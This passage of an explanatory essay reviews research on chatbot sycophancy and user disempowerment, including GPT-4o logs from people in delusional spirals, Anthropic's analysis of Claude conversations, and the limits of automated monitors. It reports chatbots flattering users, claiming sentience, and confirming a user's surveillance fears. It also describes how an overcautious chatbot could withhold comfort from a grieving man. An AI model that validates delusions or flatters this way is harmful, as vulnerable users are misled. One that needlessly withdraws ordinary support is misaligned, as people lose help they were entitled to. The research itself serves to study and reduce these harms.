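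Some of these people believed they had made great scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed they had awakened a conscious AI. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers used another language model to label the messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic according to the paper's text, but a figure caption says more than 70%. Both percentages include summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36% of chatbot messages. Therapists use such summaries to show that they have understood, and summarizing what someone said doesn't require agreeing with it. More worrying, 37.5% of chatbot messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance. In one, the chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind of thing that becomes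 "multibillion-dollar IP".

These logs can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers had none from similar people who came to no harm. GPT-4o may have flattered many users who never became deluded. The researchers say their labels describe these conversations and can't be used to identify delusional ones.

They also found that conversations tended to last more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to send or prompt them.

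The labels were often wrong. On a test sample, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The researchers checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The model could fail to distinguish role-play from sincere statements, which matters when someone writes about killing people.

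*DelusionEval* (2026) turns logs like these into a test for newer models. When researchers gave current chatbots 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, the chatbots still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. This test is more realistic than a ten-turn simulation because the histories come from real users and can be very long. But another chatbot wrote half of each history, so a new model may partly be continuing a pattern that it wouldn't have started.

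### A week of conversations with Claude

Accounts from people who come forward after a disaster can't show how common the problem is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the conversations came from Claude's consumer app.

They were looking for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They mostly measured the potential for this, since a conversation rarely shows what someone truly values. Language models rated each conversation from none to severe.

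Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

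Claude most often risked distorting reality by validating what the user already believed, rather than by inventing something. In some conversations it answered claims of surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on each confirmation. In others, people repeatedly asked what to text a partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. Some regretted it and wrote "it wasn't me". Writing these texts for people resembles the way a relative takes over someone's responsibilities, although people may also learn from help with a difficult text.

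The researchers found evidence that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and that people had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so, and the first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The rating model's severity ratings were within one level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still fall within that margin.

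In a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. OpenAI ran into the same problem with its own model, GPT-4o. The higher ratings don't prove that users preferred the harmful part, since a long, warm conversation may earn a thumbs-up for other reasons. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, though the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

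A difference in what was measured helps explain the gap between Moore and colleagues' 80% and Anthropic's 0.076%. The 80% is a share of messages in the chat logs of people chosen because something had gone wrong, and it includes mild behaviour. Anthropic's figure counts only severe cases, as a share of all conversations, including those about spreadsheets.

### What a monitor can see

Clinicians can look for enabling with a functional assessment. An automated monitor has only text to go on, and how much it can infer depends on how much text it has:

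| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Praise for a dangerous plan, or the same question asked several times | What happened yesterday, and whether the user felt better afterwards |
| Months of conversations | Questions that return sooner, or friends who drop out of the story | Other chatbots, deleted chats and life away from the screen |
| The person | What they wanted from an answer, how long the relief lasted and what they gave up | Habits that they hide, forget or don't see as a problem |
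| The family | Changes in sleep, work and company, and what relatives do themselves | Private conversations with a chatbot |

A monitor can detect some failures from a single conversation, such as when a chatbot praises someone for giving up sleep or helps them organise their compulsions. Reassurance is much harder to judge, because a correct answer such as "the chicken is cooked" looks the same whether or not it is part of a compulsion.

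Months of logs would show how often someone repeats a question. Suppose a woman asks about a mole on Monday, again on Thursday and then three times on Saturday. The shrinking gaps suggest that the answers aren't settling her fear, but she may also be asking more often because the mole is changing or her doctor told her to watch it. The logs also can't show what she does between chats. If she stops asking, she may have recovered, seen a doctor or switched to a different chatbot.

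A clinician can ask her. The Family Accommodation Scale can start that conversation with relatives, and the draft STaar interview can start it with the patient. But interviews can miss things too. Relatives may not recognise accommodation, and Sam Nelson's mother didn't know he was asking ChatGPT about drugs. Logs can also correct people's memories, such as when a patient remembers asking twice but the log shows twenty questions.

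The best evidence would combine the two. Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose that people donate their conversations and consent to having them linked to their health records. They also want researchers to measure how sure people feel after a conversation, how open they are to evidence against their beliefs, how strongly they want to continue and how they sleep. In the mania example, this would show whether the woman slept less after the chatbot praised her, which SIM-VAIL has to assume. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues for judging how a conversation develops, not only where it ends. It also warns that fixed sets of test questions become less useful once developers train models on them, which is one reason to keep collecting new conversations.

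### False alarms, privacy and ordinary comfort

Because severe cases are rare, even an accurate monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Anthropic's rate of 0.076% means 760 severe cases in a million conversations. A monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would find 684 real cases and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right. These error rates are invented, but a 1% false alarm rate is optimistic for something as ambiguous as reassurance. Checking only users who had already shown signs of vulnerability would make a larger share of the warnings correct, but would miss people who had kept their problems to themselves.

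How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the flag triggers. If it only makes the model reconsider its reply, a mistake may do very little harm. Moore and colleagues suggest a more intrusive response, having crisis workers review flagged chats and step in. They argue that giving people a phone number may not be enough, since many of the users they studied had repeated crises. A trained person could help someone who is about to act on a delusion. But with the numbers above, crisis workers would also read about 15 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, and some of the harmless ones would contain secrets the user had told nobody else.

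Privacy limits research as well as monitoring. To protect users, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and worked from summaries written by a model, so they couldn't follow anyone over time to see whether accommodation grows. A clinician can get a patient's permission to speak to a parent or partner, but a company that contacted a user's mother about their chats would in most circumstances betray that user. Monitoring might also lead the people most worried about surveillance to stop confiding in anyone, including those whose paranoia it was meant to detect.

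A chatbot that treats all comfort as a risk could also do harm. A man whose wife has just died may tell a chatbot every night that he misses her. By crude measures he looks dependent, because he comes back often, gets sympathy and may say that nobody else understands. If the chatbot starts suggesting therapy each time or offering less sympathy, he may feel that there is something wrong with grieving. SIM-VAIL partly guards against this by scoring chatbots for stigma and for dismissing people's distress. MHSafeEval likewise counts it as harm when a counsellor treats a normal emotion as a disorder. A developer who tracked only sycophancy could improve a chatbot's score by making it colder, with no warning that lonely users were worse off.

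When a monitor's result is uncertain, the chatbot could ask a question instead of refusing to help. It might say, "We've talked about this a few times. Did it help last time, and for how long?" The widower could say that talking helps him sleep. Someone with OCD might notice that the relief from the last answer wore off within ten minutes. Nobody has tested whether people would answer honestly or find the question irritating, but if the monitor flagged the widower by mistake, the question would be only a minor inconvenience to him.
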